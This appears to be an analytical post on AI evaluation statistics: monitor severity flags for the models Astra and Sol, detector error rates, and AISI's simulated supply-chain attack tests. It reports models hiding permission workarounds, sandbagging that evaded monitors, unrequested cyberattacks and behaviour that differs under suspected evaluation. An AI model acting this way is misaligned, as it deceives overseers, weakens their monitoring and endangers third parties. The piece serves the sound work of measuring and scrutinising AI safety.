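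Severity 4 is the level closest to scheming, because the monitor assigns it to actions it judges to be part of a broader misaligned plan. With no such flags in 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on their rate is about 55 in a million. OpenAI says this level has only come up in false positives or artificial tests of the monitor. That is reassuring, but a model that deliberately acted less often than the bound would probably also have produced no flags.

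The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real ending from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. After OpenAI removed every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

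However, each model wrote only the final turn of a conversation that other models had often begun, so the test can't show whether Astra would pursue a goal over many turns or episodes. OpenAI also regards the results as better evidence about its internal deployment than about outside customers, whose tasks differ. The LessWrong commentary *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing qualitative conclusions about alignment from counts on mundane tasks, and makes the same complaint about Anthropic. The objection seems right about scheming, since an agent can overreach less often while debugging and still have a hidden goal. But the counts are good evidence that Astra overreaches less than Sol on this kind of work, provided the monitor judged the two models equally well.

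### Errors in the detector

A monitor produces two kinds of error. If t is the true rate of misbehaviour, r is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags, then

rate of flags = r × t + f × (1 − t)

When t is very small, even a tiny f can account for most of the result. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes case studies in which the model hid that it had worked around its permissions or had access to a correct answer. Suppose that one coding transcript in a million contained such a cover-up, and that a detector wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 100,000. A search of a million transcripts would produce about ten false flags for one real case, so the raw rate of flags would be about ten times too high.

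People can correct false flags fairly easily by reading the eleven flagged transcripts, but missed cases are much harder to find among the other 999,989. If staff read a random 3,000 of these and found no cover-ups, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 1,000, so the million could still contain about 1,000 missed cases. A rate of one in a million therefore counts only the cover-ups that somebody found.

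The comparison between Astra and Sol could also be misleading if the monitor missed a larger share of one model's misbehaviour. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and found that Astra's is often shorter and less likely to contain incriminating evidence. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, each model would have had about 81 real cases, and there would have been no improvement.

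A difference that large seems unlikely for the actions that define severity 3. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the model's reasoning, and in its tests, monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol. The monitor's misses are a bigger concern for subtler behaviour. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, Astra could evade monitors designed to detect this.

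False flags would instead make Astra's improvement look too small. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.05% of the tasks for both models, each would have about 27 false flags. That would leave seven real cases for Astra and 46 for Sol, a drop of 85% instead of 53%. Monitor errors could therefore make the improvement look either too large or too small, and testing more tasks would not correct this.

### Two rates for the same kind of simulated attack

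AISI also tested Astra before its release to see whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that others use. The tests were simulations based on the kind of behaviour AISI had seen in its own cybersecurity runs in July. Astra was given difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools and websites, so no real system was at risk.

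Two accounts of the results give different rates. OpenAI's system card reports out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives Astra a rate of 29.2%, counting only the runs in which it carried such an attack through to the end. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed an attack. The article appeared almost four weeks after the system card and the day after UK AISI published its own post on the results.

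The two figures almost certainly describe different sets of runs. The 29.2% can't come from the same 499 samples, because 145 attacks would be 29.1% and 146 would be 29.3%. A difference in scoring can't explain the gap unless the system card used the stricter definition. Requiring a completed attack should give a lower rate than counting any out-of-scope attack, and here it is higher.

Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs behind the 29.2%. If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 runs each, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol, though multiples such as 96 would also fit. With 48 runs, the 95% interval for Astra would be about 18% to 43%, so chance alone would be a poor explanation for the difference between 29.2% and 12%. According to the system card, AISI examined a subset of runs more likely to bring out the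 behaviour. The 29.2% may come from a selection like that, but this is a guess.

The choice of scenarios can evidently change the rate by a factor of two or more, and a small change in the instructions had a much larger effect. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 samples, or 0.4%. The 95% interval is about 0.05% to 1.4%, or 500 to 14,000 attacks in a million similar episodes. At a rate of 0.4%, a test with 100 samples would have had a 67% chance of finding no attacks, and the clearer instructions could then have seemed to solve the problem completely.

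None of these rates applies directly to deployment. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. Not all of the behaviour was covert, either. Astra often asked for permission first, although it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

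Astra's record on a different test shows that a zero from one scenario could be misleading. OpenAI had planted a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task, in the infrastructure around some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every real-world boundary, since the test covered only two planted services. In AISI's simulations, Astra did attack targets outside its task.

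AISI could design its simulations because earlier models had already misbehaved in a similar way. It says that how to spot failures no previous model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.
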